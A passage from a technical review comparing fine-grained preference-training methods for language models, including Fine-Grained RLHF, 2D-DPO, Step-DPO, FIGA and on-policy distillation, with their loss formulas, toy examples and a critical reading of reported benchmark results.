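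These scores give Fine-Grained RLHF an advantage, because it was trained against the same reward models. Human annotators who marked errors in answers to 200 test questions also favoured it, finding fewer factual errors and less irrelevant or repetitive text than with preference-based RLHF. Preference-based RLHF had more relevance errors than the SFT model it started from. On completeness, Fine-Grained RLHF won 39 comparisons with preference-based RLHF, lost 19 and tied 142.

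The gap almost disappears in the overall judgement. Annotators preferred the Fine-Grained RLHF answer in 30.5% of cases (61 wins) and the other in 24.5% (49 wins), with ties in the rest. Annotators with no preference would produce a split at least this uneven about 29% of the time. Fine-Grained RLHF reduced the errors that its labels described, but the evidence that people liked its answers better is weak. The experiment also split the reward by type of error as well as placing rewards inside the answer, so it doesn't show how much the sentence-level labels contributed.

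The accuracy of the reward models is another reason for finer labels. On held-out data, the preference-based reward model predicted the annotators' choice in 57.2% of pairs, barely better than guessing. The fact model was right for 77.8% of sentences, the relevance model for 69.6% of sentence parts and the completeness model for 70.9% of pairs. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that judging a long answer as a whole is more ambiguous than looking for one kind of fault. The completeness figure needs some caution, because they built its training pairs automatically from word overlap with the passages and the corrected answers, and such pairs may be easier to predict.

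### What span labels cost and how far annotators agree

Wu and colleagues report that both labelling tasks took about 6 minutes per question, and they paid about $1.65 per question for each. They conclude that fine-grained feedback costs no more than preferences. This is true per question, but in those 6 minutes an annotator either marked and corrected one answer or compared four. Per answer, span labels therefore took about four times as long, although part of that time went into the corrected version. (FIGA derives its token labels from edits of this kind.)

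The two kinds of feedback are closer when compared by usable labels. Each question yielded about five labels on sentence parts and nearly two on sentences, and about five preference pairs that were not ties. At these rates, annotating all 3,353 answers takes around 335 hours and costs about $5,500. Both kinds of feedback cost less than demonstrations, since ASQA's creators needed about 15 minutes to write one answer.

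A common objection is that annotators disagree about where an error starts and ends. Two workers labelled the same 300 answers, and their exact spans rarely matched. Their agreement was much higher on larger units:

- They agreed for 83% of sentence parts on whether there was a relevance error.
- They agreed for 92% of sentences on whether there was a factual error.
- They agreed for 85% of answers on whether information was missing.

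Some of this agreement would occur by chance. Nearly half of the sentence parts contained an error and 75% of the answers were incomplete, so workers labelling at random at these rates would agree on about half of the sentence parts and 62% of the answers. The actual agreement was well above that, but the workers were a select group of 15, chosen after the researchers reviewed about 70 qualification tests. Wu and colleagues warn that feedback from ordinary users would be noisier.

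They dealt with the disagreement by making the labels coarser. If an annotator marked only "Sydney" as false, the whole sentence counted as false. They also discarded relevance spans shorter than five words, which usually carried little information or came from very strict workers. Their results therefore support human labels on sentences but not on single words.

### 2D-DPO: sentence scores in a DPO-style loss

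Fine-Grained RLHF keeps the full PPO pipeline and adds reward models to it, whereas *2D-DPO* (Li, He and colleagues, 2024) puts sentence scores into a DPO-style loss. GPT-4o, rather than people, scored each sentence of the responses in HelpSteer2, an open preference dataset, for helpfulness, correctness, safety, completeness and clarity, with a separate prompt for each aspect. A weighted average of the five scores, with 0.4 on correctness and 0.3 on helpfulness, gives each sentence one weight $r$.

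The loss then compares sentences. If the chosen response has $S_w$ sentences and the rejected one $S_l$, the method takes $N = \min(S_w, S_l)$ sentences from each, the best from the chosen response and the worst from the rejected one. It pairs the best with the worst, the second best with the second worst, and so on:

$$L = -\sum_{k=1}^{N} \log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,r_{w,k}\,\Delta(w_k) - r_{l,k}\,\Delta(l_k)\,]\big)$$

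$\Delta$ is DPO's log ratio, summed over the tokens of one sentence. The published code gives a sentence a weight of 1 if its score is 0 and 2 if it has the top score of 4, then rescales the weights to average 1. Suppose a chosen response has two sentences, one scored 0 and one scored 4. With $\beta = 0.2$, the first training step raises the log-probability of each token with a weight of 0.07 in the first sentence and 0.13 in the second. DPO would use 0.10 for both.

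Li and colleagues want training to push down bad sentences in the rejected response harder than good ones, but the code seems to work against this because it gives bad sentences the smaller weight here too. Choosing the worst sentences partly offsets the problem when the rejected response is the longer one. When it is the shorter one, all its sentences enter the loss, and a good sentence is pushed down up to twice as hard as a bad one.

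Li and colleagues compared 2D-DPO with several other losses on the same responses. They also tested 1D-DPO, which uses only the helpfulness scores. The table gives win rates on Arena-Hard, length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 and scores on MT-Bench.

| Method | Qwen2-7B: Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval | MT-Bench | Llama-3-8B: Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.1% | 30.68% | 7.31 | 25.4% | 27.08% | 7.25 |
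| DPO | 29.4% | 29.07% | 7.28 | 25.9% | 31.68% | 7.20 |
| TDPO | 25.9% | 29.81% | 7.26 | 23.4% | 28.57% | 7.38 |
| 1D-DPO | 29.8% | 31.07% | 7.31 | 26.7% | 31.78% | 7.34 |
| 2D-DPO | 30.3% | 31.51% | 7.43 | 27.0% | 32.06% | 7.44 |

2D-DPO leads in every column, but on Arena-Hard its lead over DPO is about one point, and the reported confidence intervals are about two points either way. The lead also depends on $\beta$. All the methods in the table used 0.2, the best of the five values that Li and colleagues tried for 2D-DPO on Qwen2. At the other four values, 2D-DPO scored between 27.4% and 29.2% on Arena-Hard, below DPO's 29.4%. Its lead over TDPO is clearer on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0, though TDPO was trained only on pair labels, while 2D-DPO had GPT-4o's judgements of every sentence. A GPT-4 model also judged the results, so 2D-DPO may have gained from learning the preferences of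 a closely related model. Among the limitations of their work, Li and colleagues list that they compared against only one fine-grained baseline and used small models.

### Step-DPO: judging one step of a solution

*Step-DPO* (Lai, Tian and colleagues, 2024) applied the same idea to mathematics, where the natural unit is a step of reasoning. Lai and colleagues collected wrong solutions from the model, and GPT-4 or a person found the first wrong step in each. The model then continued from the last correct step until some attempts reached the right answer, and the first step of such an attempt became the chosen step. The loss is DPO's, applied to the chosen and wrong steps, with the problem and the earlier correct steps as the prompt, so it does not penalise the correct opening of a failed solution. Training on 10,000 pairs raised accuracy on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, by between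 1.0 point for a 7-billion-parameter SFT model and 3.0 points for a 72-billion-parameter one. In a direct comparison on 5,000 pairs, the larger model went from 61.7% to 62.5% with DPO and 64.1% with Step-DPO. The smaller model went from 54.8% to 55.0% with DPO and 55.8% with Step-DPO, a difference of 40 problems out of 5,000 between the two methods. When GPT-4 wrote the corrected steps, the smaller model reached only 55.1%, which Lai and colleagues attribute to training on text that the model would rarely produce itself.

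### When a text is more than the sum of its sentences

Adding up scores for separate sentences assumes that each one can be scored independently. In the kangaroo example, a true but irrelevant sentence has a net reward of +0.2, so a model can raise its total by padding the answer. Wu and colleagues saw this effect when they trained without the relevance reward, as answers became 76% longer and copied large parts of the passages. Without the fact reward, the model answered briefly, ignored the passages and invented facts. With all three rewards, relevance and completeness still conflicted, and reducing the relevance weight from 0.4 to 0.2 lengthened the average answer by almost half. Each weight therefore sets a trade-off that a person comparing whole answers would make implicitly.

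Completeness is the hardest quality to score sentence by sentence, because no sentence is incomplete by itself. Fine-Grained RLHF scores it once, for the whole answer. 2D-DPO gives each sentence a running total, which is meant to rise as the response covers more of the request. If a user asks three questions and the response ends with "I hope this helps", that last sentence can get the full completeness score although it answers nothing. The toxicity experiment avoided this problem by rewarding the change that each sentence caused, and Li and colleagues could have scored completeness the same way.

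The steps of a mathematical solution fit the assumption better, since one wrong step usually invalidates the steps after it. But Xu, Mao and colleagues object in *Full-Step-DPO* (2025) that Step-DPO learns from only the first wrong step. Their loss gives every step its own reward.

### Labels made by models

When a model writes the labels, its mistakes enter the training signal. Li and colleagues had five people check GPT-4's scores on each of 500 samples, and counted a score as wrong if at least three rejected it. By this measure, GPT-4 was right 99.4% of the time on safety, 94.9% on correctness, 91.1% on clarity, 87.3% on helpfulness and 84.7% on completeness. The check is lenient, because people reviewing an existing score may accept one they would not have given themselves.

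Li and colleagues trained a cheaper labeller, a 72-billion-parameter model that imitates the scores. It matched them 74.5% of the time on helpfulness and 71.5% on clarity. Three rounds of 2D-DPO with its labels still raised Qwen2's Arena-Hard win rate from 25.1% to 30.7%, about as much as the original labels did. Label errors at this rate don't appear to be what limits the method.

Much of the recent work concerns reasoning, and most of it replaces human labels. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes a shift in preference training from whole solutions to single steps. In one of its examples, Step-Controlled DPO generates wrong solutions whose errors begin at a chosen step, so nobody has to locate the errors afterwards. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) lists other sources of step labels, including stronger models and tree search,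 which estimates the value of each step by exploring many ways to continue the solution. Similar methods now label the steps of agents that carry out long tasks.

Many of these step labels are judgements on final answers. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) includes a version of Step-DPO that gets its labels from a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. A step counts as correct if it is consistent with a correct final answer across at least eight sampled continuations. This test can reject a valid step if the model can't finish the problem, or accept a wrong one if the model later corrects the mistake. The label therefore measures how useful the step is to this particular model, which may differ from whether the step is valid.

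Judging how useful a step is may be enough for training. *GPO* (2025) proves that, if the preference between two steps follows their advantage, step-by-step DPO has the same optimum as training on the model's own solutions with each step given a weight that grows exponentially with its advantage. Its version of DPO, which concentrates on critical steps, beat ordinary DPO by 1 to 7 points on all seven scores in its comparison.

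## FIGA: token labels taken from edits, tested against RRHF and DPO

When someone changes "Sydney" to "Canberra" in an answer, the edit marks one word as wrong and another as right. *Beyond Imitation* (Guo, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) uses this idea in a training method called FIGA. ChatGPT corrects a model's bad answers with as few changes as possible, a program finds the changed tokens, and the model trains on those. The paper tests FIGA against SFT, PPO, RRHF and DPO on the same 7-billion-parameter model, which allows a direct comparison of ranking-based, token-level and curated-data training.

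### How ChatGPT's corrections became a dataset

The dataset is called SPA, for SubPar Alignment, because it contains only prompts that the starting model handles badly. Guo and colleagues built it in five steps:

1. Collect prompts with a good reference response from five public datasets. These include Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless pairs, user conversations with ChatGPT, and OpenOrca, a set of instructions with answers from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5.
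2. Have Alpaca-7B answer each prompt.
3. Score both responses with a public reward model. Keep the prompt only if Alpaca's response scores below 1, the reference scores above 3 and the gap is more than 3.5.
4. Ask ChatGPT for the main fault in Alpaca's response: inaccurate content, missing detail, poor structure, or something else such as harmful content.
5. Ask ChatGPT to correct that fault with the help of the reference, while keeping the number of edits low.

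This left 17,333 prompts, each with Alpaca's initial response and a revised one. Guo and colleagues estimate that ChatGPT's work cost $21.45.

They argue that a model has trouble learning from text very unlike its own, so they didn't train on the references directly. Turning Alpaca's response into the reference takes about 76 edits on average, while ChatGPT's revisions needed only 39. On the reward model's scale, Alpaca's responses averaged −1.07, the revisions 1.78 and the references 3.94, so the revisions closed 57% of the gap between responses and references with about half as many edits.

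### From edits to weights

The Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of additions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. Computing it also shows which tokens changed. FIGA calls a token good if ChatGPT added it or put it in place of another, and bad if ChatGPT deleted or replaced it. The loss is

$$L = -\sum_{t \in \text{good}} \log \pi_\theta(\tilde y_t \mid x, \tilde y_{<t}) \;+\; 0.5 \sum_{t \in \text{bad}} \log \pi_\theta(\hat y_t \mid x, \hat y_{<t})$$

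where $\tilde y$ is the revised response and $\hat y$ the initial one. Good tokens have a weight of 1 and unchanged tokens a weight of 0. Bad tokens have a weight of 0.5, but only if their log-probability is above −0.6, which means that the model gave them a probability of more than about 55%.

In the toy example, ChatGPT replaces "Sydney" with "Canberra". "Canberra" is a good token with a log-probability of −1.2, so it adds 1.2 to the loss. "Sydney" is a bad token with a log-probability of −0.5, which is above the threshold, so it adds 0.5 × (−0.5) = −0.25. The loss is 1.2 − 0.25 = 0.95, compared with 1.7 for SFT on the Canberra answer. The other tokens, including the full stops, add nothing to the loss.

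The penalty on "Sydney" matters less than it seems to, because raising the probability of "Canberra" already lowers that of "Sydney". On the raw scores, which the network converts into probabilities, the "Canberra" term pushes "Sydney" down with a strength of 0.61, and the penalty adds 0.20.

The penalty can also do damage. Its push on a bad token's raw score is 0.5 times one minus the token's probability, so it gets stronger as the token gets rarer. At a probability of 5% the push is 0.475, and it approaches 0.5 as the probability falls further. DPO's push fades as the two responses move apart. FIGA's penalty does not fade this way, but the threshold keeps it away from tokens that the model would rarely produce anyway.

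FIGA's labels and loss both apply to single tokens, but nobody judged the tokens individually. ChatGPT rewrote a response, and every change counts equally. If its rewrite were "The capital of Australia is Canberra." and "of", "Australia" and "Canberra" were all new, the three words would have the same weight, although only "Canberra" corrects anything. Li and colleagues, who developed 2D-DPO, object that signals such as edit distance can be noisy and hard to interpret.

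### The main comparison

Guo and colleagues used seven measures. The first is the score the same reward model gave to responses to 3,608 test prompts from the source datasets. MMLU tests knowledge with multiple-choice questions, TruthfulQA uses questions that invite common false beliefs, and CrowS-Pairs and WinoGender test for social bias. For the last two measures, ChatGPT rated responses to the open-ended prompts in Vicuna and WizardLM from 1 to 10. The average covers all seven, with the reward multiplied by 10 and the CrowS-Pairs score subtracted from 100.

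The baselines also include Chain of Hindsight (CoH), which puts phrases such as "A helpful answer" before training responses and then uses SFT. PPO appears twice because it learns by trial and error and usually needs more data. The averages in the last two columns of the table were recomputed from the published scores.

| Method | Reward | TruthfulQA | Average | Average without TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
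| Alpaca-7B, before training | 3.96 | 33.7 | 31.7 | 31.4 |
| SFT | 4.56 | 22.0 | 31.1 | 32.6 |
| PPO, same prompts | 4.06 | 30.1 | 31.5 | 31.7 |
| PPO, 85,000 prompts | 4.54 | 36.7 | 33.1 | 32.6 |
| CoH | 4.24 | 28.2 | 31.3 | 31.8 |
| RRHF | 4.23 | 32.9 | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| DPO | 4.23 | 34.8 | 32.7 | 32.3 |
| FIGA | 4.62 | 42.0 | 34.9 | 33.7 |

The published table lists averages of 32.7 for CoH and 31.3 for RRHF, but the individual scores average 31.3 for CoH and 32.7 for RRHF. All the other averages match the individual scores, so these two appear to have been swapped. With the averages corrected, RRHF ties with DPO instead of trailing it by 1.4 points and falling below the starting model.

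FIGA has the highest reward and the highest average, but its reward is only 0.06 above SFT's. Its average is 2.2 points above DPO's, with 46% of that lead coming from TruthfulQA and another 25% from the reward. The two sets of open-ended prompts, which are closest to ordinary chatbot use, contribute 8% together, because they are scored from 1 to 10 and the other scores use scales of up to 100.

Without TruthfulQA, FIGA still comes first, but it leads RRHF by only 1.0 point and SFT by 1.2. SFT moves from last place to ahead of DPO and roughly level with RRHF and the PPO run on 85,000 prompts. FIGA's TruthfulQA score also rose from 26.3 with 4,000 training examples to 33.2 with 8,000 and 42.0 with all 17,333, while Alpaca scored 33.7 before this training. FIGA may need a lot of data to make a model more truthful, or the score may be unstable.

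In a small human evaluation, three people compared FIGA's responses with each baseline's on 30 Vicuna prompts, and the majority decided each comparison. FIGA won 73% of the comparisons with RRHF and 73% with DPO. If the methods were equally good, either result would occur by chance less than 2% of the time. FIGA won 17 of 30 comparisons (57%) against SFT and the same number against CoH, which is compatible with no difference. It won 40% against ChatGPT. The human results therefore match the table in favoring FIGA over the two ranking-based methods, but they give little evidence that it beat plain imitation.

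### How much comes from the data and how much from the loss

Guo and colleagues removed or changed one part of FIGA at a time. The last column of the table again leaves out TruthfulQA.

| Version | Part changed | Average | Average without TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full FIGA | none | 34.9 | 33.7 |
| No reward filtering | data | 32.1 | 32.6 |
| References instead of revisions | data | 31.1 | 31.8 |
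| No penalty on bad tokens | loss | 34.2 | 33.7 |
| Unchanged tokens weighted 0.3 | loss | 33.0 | 33.2 |
| Penalty on all bad tokens | loss | 28.1 | 28.8 |

The two data steps matter most. Dropping the filter lowers the score by 2.8 points, and dropping the revision lowers it by 3.8. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from training on Alpaca's failures and correcting them lightly, and an ordinary preference dataset does neither. The source of the prompts also matters. With 3,971 training examples in each case, FIGA averaged 32.8 on instruction data and 30.5 on preference data, and the second score is below the starting model's.

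Removing the penalty on bad tokens lowers the average score by only 0.7 points. The whole drop comes from TruthfulQA, since the average of the other six scores doesn't change. This fits the toy example, where rewarding the right word produces most of the effect. Without the penalty, FIGA is SFT on the changed tokens alone. Giving unchanged tokens a weight of 0.3 lowers the average score by 1.9 points, and three quarters of that drop again comes from TruthfulQA.

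Penalising every bad token gave the worst results, with the average falling to 28.1 and the reward to 3.01, both well below the starting model. Penalising only the improbable bad tokens gave an average of 29.3. A loss term that lowers probabilities without limit can harm a model quickly, even when it targets only tokens that ChatGPT removed.

Guo and colleagues also tried replacing edit distance with ChatGPT's scores for how much each word improved the response, and rewarded words according to those scores. The average was 31.4, or 31.6 when every word with a score above zero counted equally. Rewarding every word that didn't occur in the initial response gave 32.7. The comparable figure for edit distance, with no penalty, is 34.2. At least with the prompt they used, ChatGPT's edits gave better labels than its scores for single words.

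The data and the loss can't be separated completely, because the edits produce the labels. Without the revision step, the program compares Alpaca's response with the reference and finds twice as many edits, so far more tokens get a weight of 1. That version is closer to ordinary SFT on the references, and both average 31.1.

### Reasons to doubt the size of the lead

Guo and colleagues say only that they trained the SFT baseline on pairs of data, so it isn't clear whether it learned from the reference responses or the revised ones. In their theoretical discussion, they describe SFT as FIGA without revision and with equal weights, which suggests that it used the references. If so, FIGA's lead over SFT combines the effects of better training text and a better loss. If SFT used the revisions, the lead shows what the loss adds. A baseline labelled as SFT on the revised responses would have settled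 the question with little extra work.

FIGA also had advantages that the other methods lacked. The reward model that selected the training data also graded the test responses, and ChatGPT both wrote the revisions and rated the open-ended answers. The researchers compared weights for FIGA on the benchmarks in the main table, but ran RRHF and DPO with the settings that the original papers recommend. SFT benefited too, because they kept whichever of its five training epochs had the highest reward on the test prompts. This may explain why its reward is so high.

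The tie between RRHF and DPO also looks unusual beside a more recent comparison. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) tests both on Llama 3 8B, starting from an SFT model. DPO won 38.5% of the Arena-Hard comparisons and RRHF 26.0%, and their length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval were 22.9% and 11.3%. DPO also led on the instruction-tuned version of the model, by 54.0% to 41.9% on Arena-Hard. The data and models differ from those in FIGA's tests, but a DPO run with more tuning might have come closer to FIGA.

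Guo and colleagues trained only one starting model, Alpaca-7B, and their tables don't show variation between runs. The appendix lists a second result for the same weights, with an average of 34.7 instead of 34.9. If this is a repeated run and not a mislabelled row, the WinoGender score changed by 2.5 points between runs, almost exactly FIGA's lead over DPO on that test.

### Other ways to learn from edited responses

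Later methods kept the minimal edits but changed what the loss does with them. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pairwise Data for Direct Preference Optimization*, asked GPT-4 to rewrite the rejected response of each preference pair, using the chosen response as a guide. The rewritten response replaces the chosen one, and the pair goes into DPO-BMC, the modified DPO loss whose larger reward gaps came up earlier. Each changed token gets the weight

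$$\lambda_t = 1 + \min\!\left(\frac{1}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})},\; \delta\right)$$

where $\delta$ is a cap. Unchanged tokens have a weight of 1, so they still count, and the weights follow the model as it changes.

DPO-BMC's rule contradicts FIGA's treatment of bad tokens. Suppose the wrong answer is the Australian city "Wagga Wagga", with one token for each word, and the model gives the first "Wagga" a probability of 5% and the second 95%. FIGA ignores the first word and penalises the second, while DPO-BMC puts more weight on the first. Jiang and colleagues found this pattern in real wrong passages, where the opening token tends to be improbable and the later ones probable because they follow naturally from it. The mistake is starting the passage, so their rule makes more sense here.

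Guo and colleagues' ablation seems to show the opposite, since FIGA got much worse when it penalised only improbable tokens. The results probably differ because DPO-BMC applies its weights inside the DPO loss, whose gradient shrinks once the rewritten response scores well above the rejected one, so acting on improbable tokens does less harm. Jiang and colleagues also tried creating pairs by degrading the chosen response, but got worse results.

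In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), annotators highlighted passages they liked or disliked in 277 responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and selected reasons for each. The same model then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time, from left to right, which produced chains of small improvements, 1,303 in total. The researchers trained the model on different pairs from these chains, and four people compared the results. Their judgements were converted to Elo ratings, in which a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time.

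| Training data | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None | 1383 |
| SFT on the final rewrites | 1377 |
| Pairs of separate responses, ranked by people | 1465 |
| Original response and the version with one passage corrected | 1525 |
| Original response and the final rewrite | 1612 |
| Each version and the one before it | 1634 |

Edited pairs did better than the usual ranked pairs, and the human feedback took only 9% longer to collect (455 seconds per pair of responses, up from 419). The best method scored 169 points above ranked pairs, which corresponds to winning about 73% of the time. The last two rows are too close to tell apart with only 263 human comparisons, so the small intermediate steps may add little to the final rewrite.

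SFT on the rewrites didn't help, perhaps because there were only 277 examples and much of their text was the model's own. FIGA would have ignored the unchanged text, but CH-Wang and colleagues didn't test a version of SFT that did. Their results show that a model can improve by learning from the contrast between two versions of a text even when imitating the better one doesn't help.

DPO can perform poorly on pairs of very similar responses. When CH-Wang and colleagues used it on the step-by-step pairs, training sometimes collapsed. They got better results with a loss designed for edited pairs, introduced in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024). That paper also points out that a preference pair shows which response is better but not whether either is good. About 80% of the winning responses in UltraFeedback came from models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so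 a model at that level could learn worse behavior by imitating them.

The same problem arises when users edit responses themselves. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) notes that a user may correct only part of a response, and SFT then teaches the model the uncorrected part too. The original and edited responses are still useful as a pair, because the edited one is better. FIGA's revisions are also partial corrections, with rewards far below those of the references. FIGA gives unchanged tokens a weight of 0, which limits how much of the remaining weakness the model learns.

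### Later tests of FIGA

FIGA did badly in the most detailed later test. *Improving Large Language Models via Fine-grained Reinforcement Learning with Minimum Editing Constraint* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) used it as one of the baselines for a new method, RLMEC. Two of FIGA's developers worked on that paper, so they presumably knew how to run FIGA. The table gives average accuracy on four sets of multiple-choice questions.

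| Method | 7B model | 13B model |
|---|---|---|
| SFT starting model | 58.89% | 64.70% |
| SFT on the model's own correct solutions and rewritten wrong ones | 60.85% | 66.30% |
| DPO | 60.42% | 66.43% |
| FIGA | 54.88% | 55.15% |
| RLMEC | 62.12% | 68.61% |

FIGA scored 4 points below the starting model at 7 billion parameters and almost 10 points below at 13 billion. On ARC, one of the four sets, the larger model dropped from 62.46% to 46.34%. A drop this large suggests that training damaged the model, much as the penalty on all bad tokens did in the original ablation. Chen and colleagues don't explain the result and give no maths scores for FIGA. Reasoning questions also differ from the chat prompts that Guo and colleagues mostly used.

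RLMEC learns from minimal edits too. Claude 2 corrected wrong solutions with as few changes as possible, and a second model learned to do the same. During reinforcement learning, this rewriting model assigns a probability to each token in the policy's solution. A token it would replace gets a low probability and therefore a negative reward. RLMEC also trains the policy to reproduce the corrected solution, with more weight on the changed tokens.

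In an ablation on the 13-billion-parameter model, removing this imitation cut accuracy on GSM8K from 58.15% to 7.35%. Removing the token-level rewards instead left accuracy on GSM8K slightly higher, at 58.38%, and lowered it by less than a point on the other three reported tests. As with FIGA, corrected text contributed more than finer penalties. Still, RLMEC as a whole beat SFT with rewritten solutions by 1.3 and 2.3 points, so the rest of the method also helped.

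*TLCR* (2024), from a group with no ties to FIGA's developers, also used FIGA as a baseline. Like FIGA, it takes token labels from edits: GPT-4 rewrites a rejected response, and edit distance determines the labels. A classifier trained on these labels predicts from the context whether a token is good or bad. During PPO, it gives every new token a reward between −1 and 1, so "Sydney" might get −0.8 and an unremarkable word a value near 0. The classifier can score text that nobody has edited, whereas FIGA has labels only for the 17,333 texts that ChatGPT edited. The researchers report better results on open-ended prompts than with fixed token rewards or whole-response rewards.

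Some recent comparisons of token-level methods leave out FIGA. *GAW-PO* (2026), for example, tests a new way of weighting tokens in DPO against TIS-DPO and two newer token-weighting methods. All of these methods start from ordinary preference pairs and need no edited responses.

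## On-policy distillation: a teacher model scores every token

FIGA learns from texts that ChatGPT corrected once, before training began. On-policy distillation gets new labels throughout training from a second language model, the teacher. The model being trained, the student, writes a response, and the teacher computes the probability of each token in it. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. "On-policy" means that the current student writes the text, and "distillation" is the older name for training one network to imitate another. Both the labels and the loss apply to single tokens, and the labels contain information that no preference pair holds.

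### One training step

1. The student writes a response to a prompt.
2. The teacher reads the prompt and the response, and computes its probability distribution over the next token at every position. It writes nothing itself, so a single pass through the network is enough.
3. The training code compares the two distributions at each position and adjusts the student to reduce the difference.

The usual measure of the difference is the reverse KL divergence,

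$$L = \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big), \qquad y \sim \pi_\theta$$

On-policy distillation uses the KL penalty from RLHF, with the teacher in place of the reference model. *On-Policy Distillation*, an October 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, notes that code with this penalty already in place needs only a one-line change. A version that needs less computation scores only the token the student wrote, using its log-probability under the teacher minus its log-probability under the student.

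In the toy example, the student gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.30, "Sydney" 0.61 and all other tokens combined 0.09. Suppose the teacher assigns 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02.

| Fourth token | Student | Teacher | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.30 | 0.95 | +1.15 |
| Sydney | 0.61 | 0.03 | −3.01 |
| anything else | 0.09 | 0.02 | −1.50 |

The average of the scores, weighted by the student's probabilities, is −1.63, which is minus the KL divergence at this position. The tokens in "The capital is" score close to zero if the two models agree on them. The full stop after "Sydney" also scores close to zero, because the teacher scores each token given the text before it, and a full stop fits there. DPO and RRHF can't separate a mistake from the harmless text after it in this way.

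Thinking Machines Lab found the same pattern in a real answer. A 4-billion-parameter student answered a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as if it were plain arithmetic. The teacher gave its worst scores to the words that began the wrong line of reasoning, and barely penalised the wrong final answer, which followed from the earlier reasoning.

Reverse KL works poorly when the student gives the right word a very low probability. If "Canberra" had a probability of 0.001, the student would almost never write it, and lowering "Sydney" would mostly raise other words that were already likely. Forward KL, which TDPO uses, would push up the raw score of "Canberra" with a strength of about 0.95. Partly for this reason, developers usually run SFT first, which can introduce words and habits that reverse KL then refines.

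### What SFT on the teacher's text leaves out

A developer can also run SFT on answers written by the same teacher. The student then gets one target token per position instead of a probability for every possible token. Averaged over enough samples, the two kinds of target are equivalent. The remaining difference is that the teacher writes the text before each target in SFT, while the student writes it in on-policy distillation.

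SFT trains the student to continue only text that the teacher wrote. The teacher in the toy example rarely writes "The capital is Sydney", so its answers rarely show how to recover from that mistake. A student that makes it has to continue from text unlike its training data, and in a long solution one error easily leads to another. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) traces the remedy to DAgger, a 2011 method for learning from an expert's demonstrations. In the worst case, the total harm from small imitation errors grows with the square of the task's length. DAgger slows this growth by asking the expert about situations the learner actually reaches, provided that the expert knows how to recover from them.

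*On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023) tested this with generalised knowledge distillation (GKD), which lets developers choose the divergence and the share of the training text that the student writes. The teacher was a T5 model with about 3 billion parameters, and the students were T5 models with 77 to 800 million. Averaged over the student sizes, the gains from GKD were 2.1 times those from the usual distillation methods on summarisation, 1.7 times on translation and 1.9 times on school maths. On summarisation, GKD with 5% of the news articles and no human summaries beat standard distillation with all the articles and their summaries.

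The gains for general instructions were much smaller. GKD raised MMLU accuracy by 1 point, where the teacher had led the student by almost 17 points. Reverse KL worked much better than forward KL in that experiment, but forward KL did well on maths, so the best divergence seems to depend on the task.

### The comparisons with reinforcement learning

The method became widely known through *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), which describes how Alibaba's Qwen team trained its smaller models. These students first learned from the teachers' written answers, then from on-policy distillation with Qwen3-32B or Qwen3-235B-A22B as the teacher. For the 8-billion-parameter student, the team compared the second stage with reinforcement learning on benchmarks including AIME'24, a set of 30 competition maths problems, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

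| Training of Qwen3-8B | AIME'24 | GPQA-Diamond | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on the teachers' answers | 55.0% | 55.6% | not reported |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
| The same, then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

The gap on AIME'24 is about two problems out of 30, although the team averaged results over 64 attempts at each problem. The tenfold difference in cost is the stronger result, but as Song and Zheng point out, it excludes the cost of building the teacher. Both teachers had gone through reinforcement learning. The Qwen team wanted those models anyway and distilled six smaller ones, so the extra cost per student was low. A developer who had to train a teacher first could easily spend more than reinforcement learning would have cost.

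Thinking Machines Lab reproduced the result with its own code. It trained Qwen3-8B-Base with SFT on 400,000 prompts with answers from another reasoning model, QwQ-32B, which brought the student to 60% on AIME'24. On-policy distillation then raised it to 70% in about 150 steps. The lab estimated the computation in floating-point operations:

| Stage | Student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on 400,000 prompts, to 60% | 3.8 × 10²⁰ | 8.5 × 10²⁰ |
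| More SFT, to about 70% (extrapolated) | 1.5 × 10²¹ | 3.4 × 10²¹ |
| On-policy distillation, to 70% | 8.2 × 10¹⁹ | 8.4 × 10¹⁹ |

From these figures, the lab concludes that more SFT would take 9 times as much compute as distillation if the teacher's answers already exist, and about 30 times as much if the teacher still has to write them. In the first case, it estimates that SFT would take about 18 times as many GPU hours, because scoring finished text runs efficiently in parallel. It estimates that reinforcement learning takes about as much compute as the additional SFT.

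The lab never ran the larger SFT job, with 2 million prompts, but extrapolated from smaller runs. Its comparison with reinforcement learning also depends on assumptions about the computing set-up for SFT. Both routes start from the 60% model, and including the cost of training the student to that point in both totals reduces the saving from ninefold to about 3.5-fold. The lab based its cost figures on a 32B teacher, but the actual run used Qwen3-8B, the finished version of the student model, because it worked slightly better. The run therefore recovered abilities that the Qwen team had already trained into this network.

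In a second experiment, the lab trained Qwen3-8B-Base on maths with reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then distilled the result into a copy of the original base model. The copy matched its teacher in fewer than 10 steps, which the lab estimates took 50 to 100 times less computation. The lab's explanation is that reinforcement learning uses most of its computation to search for a strategy, whereas distillation only has to teach the final one. The first model still needs that search, so the reduction applies only to later models.

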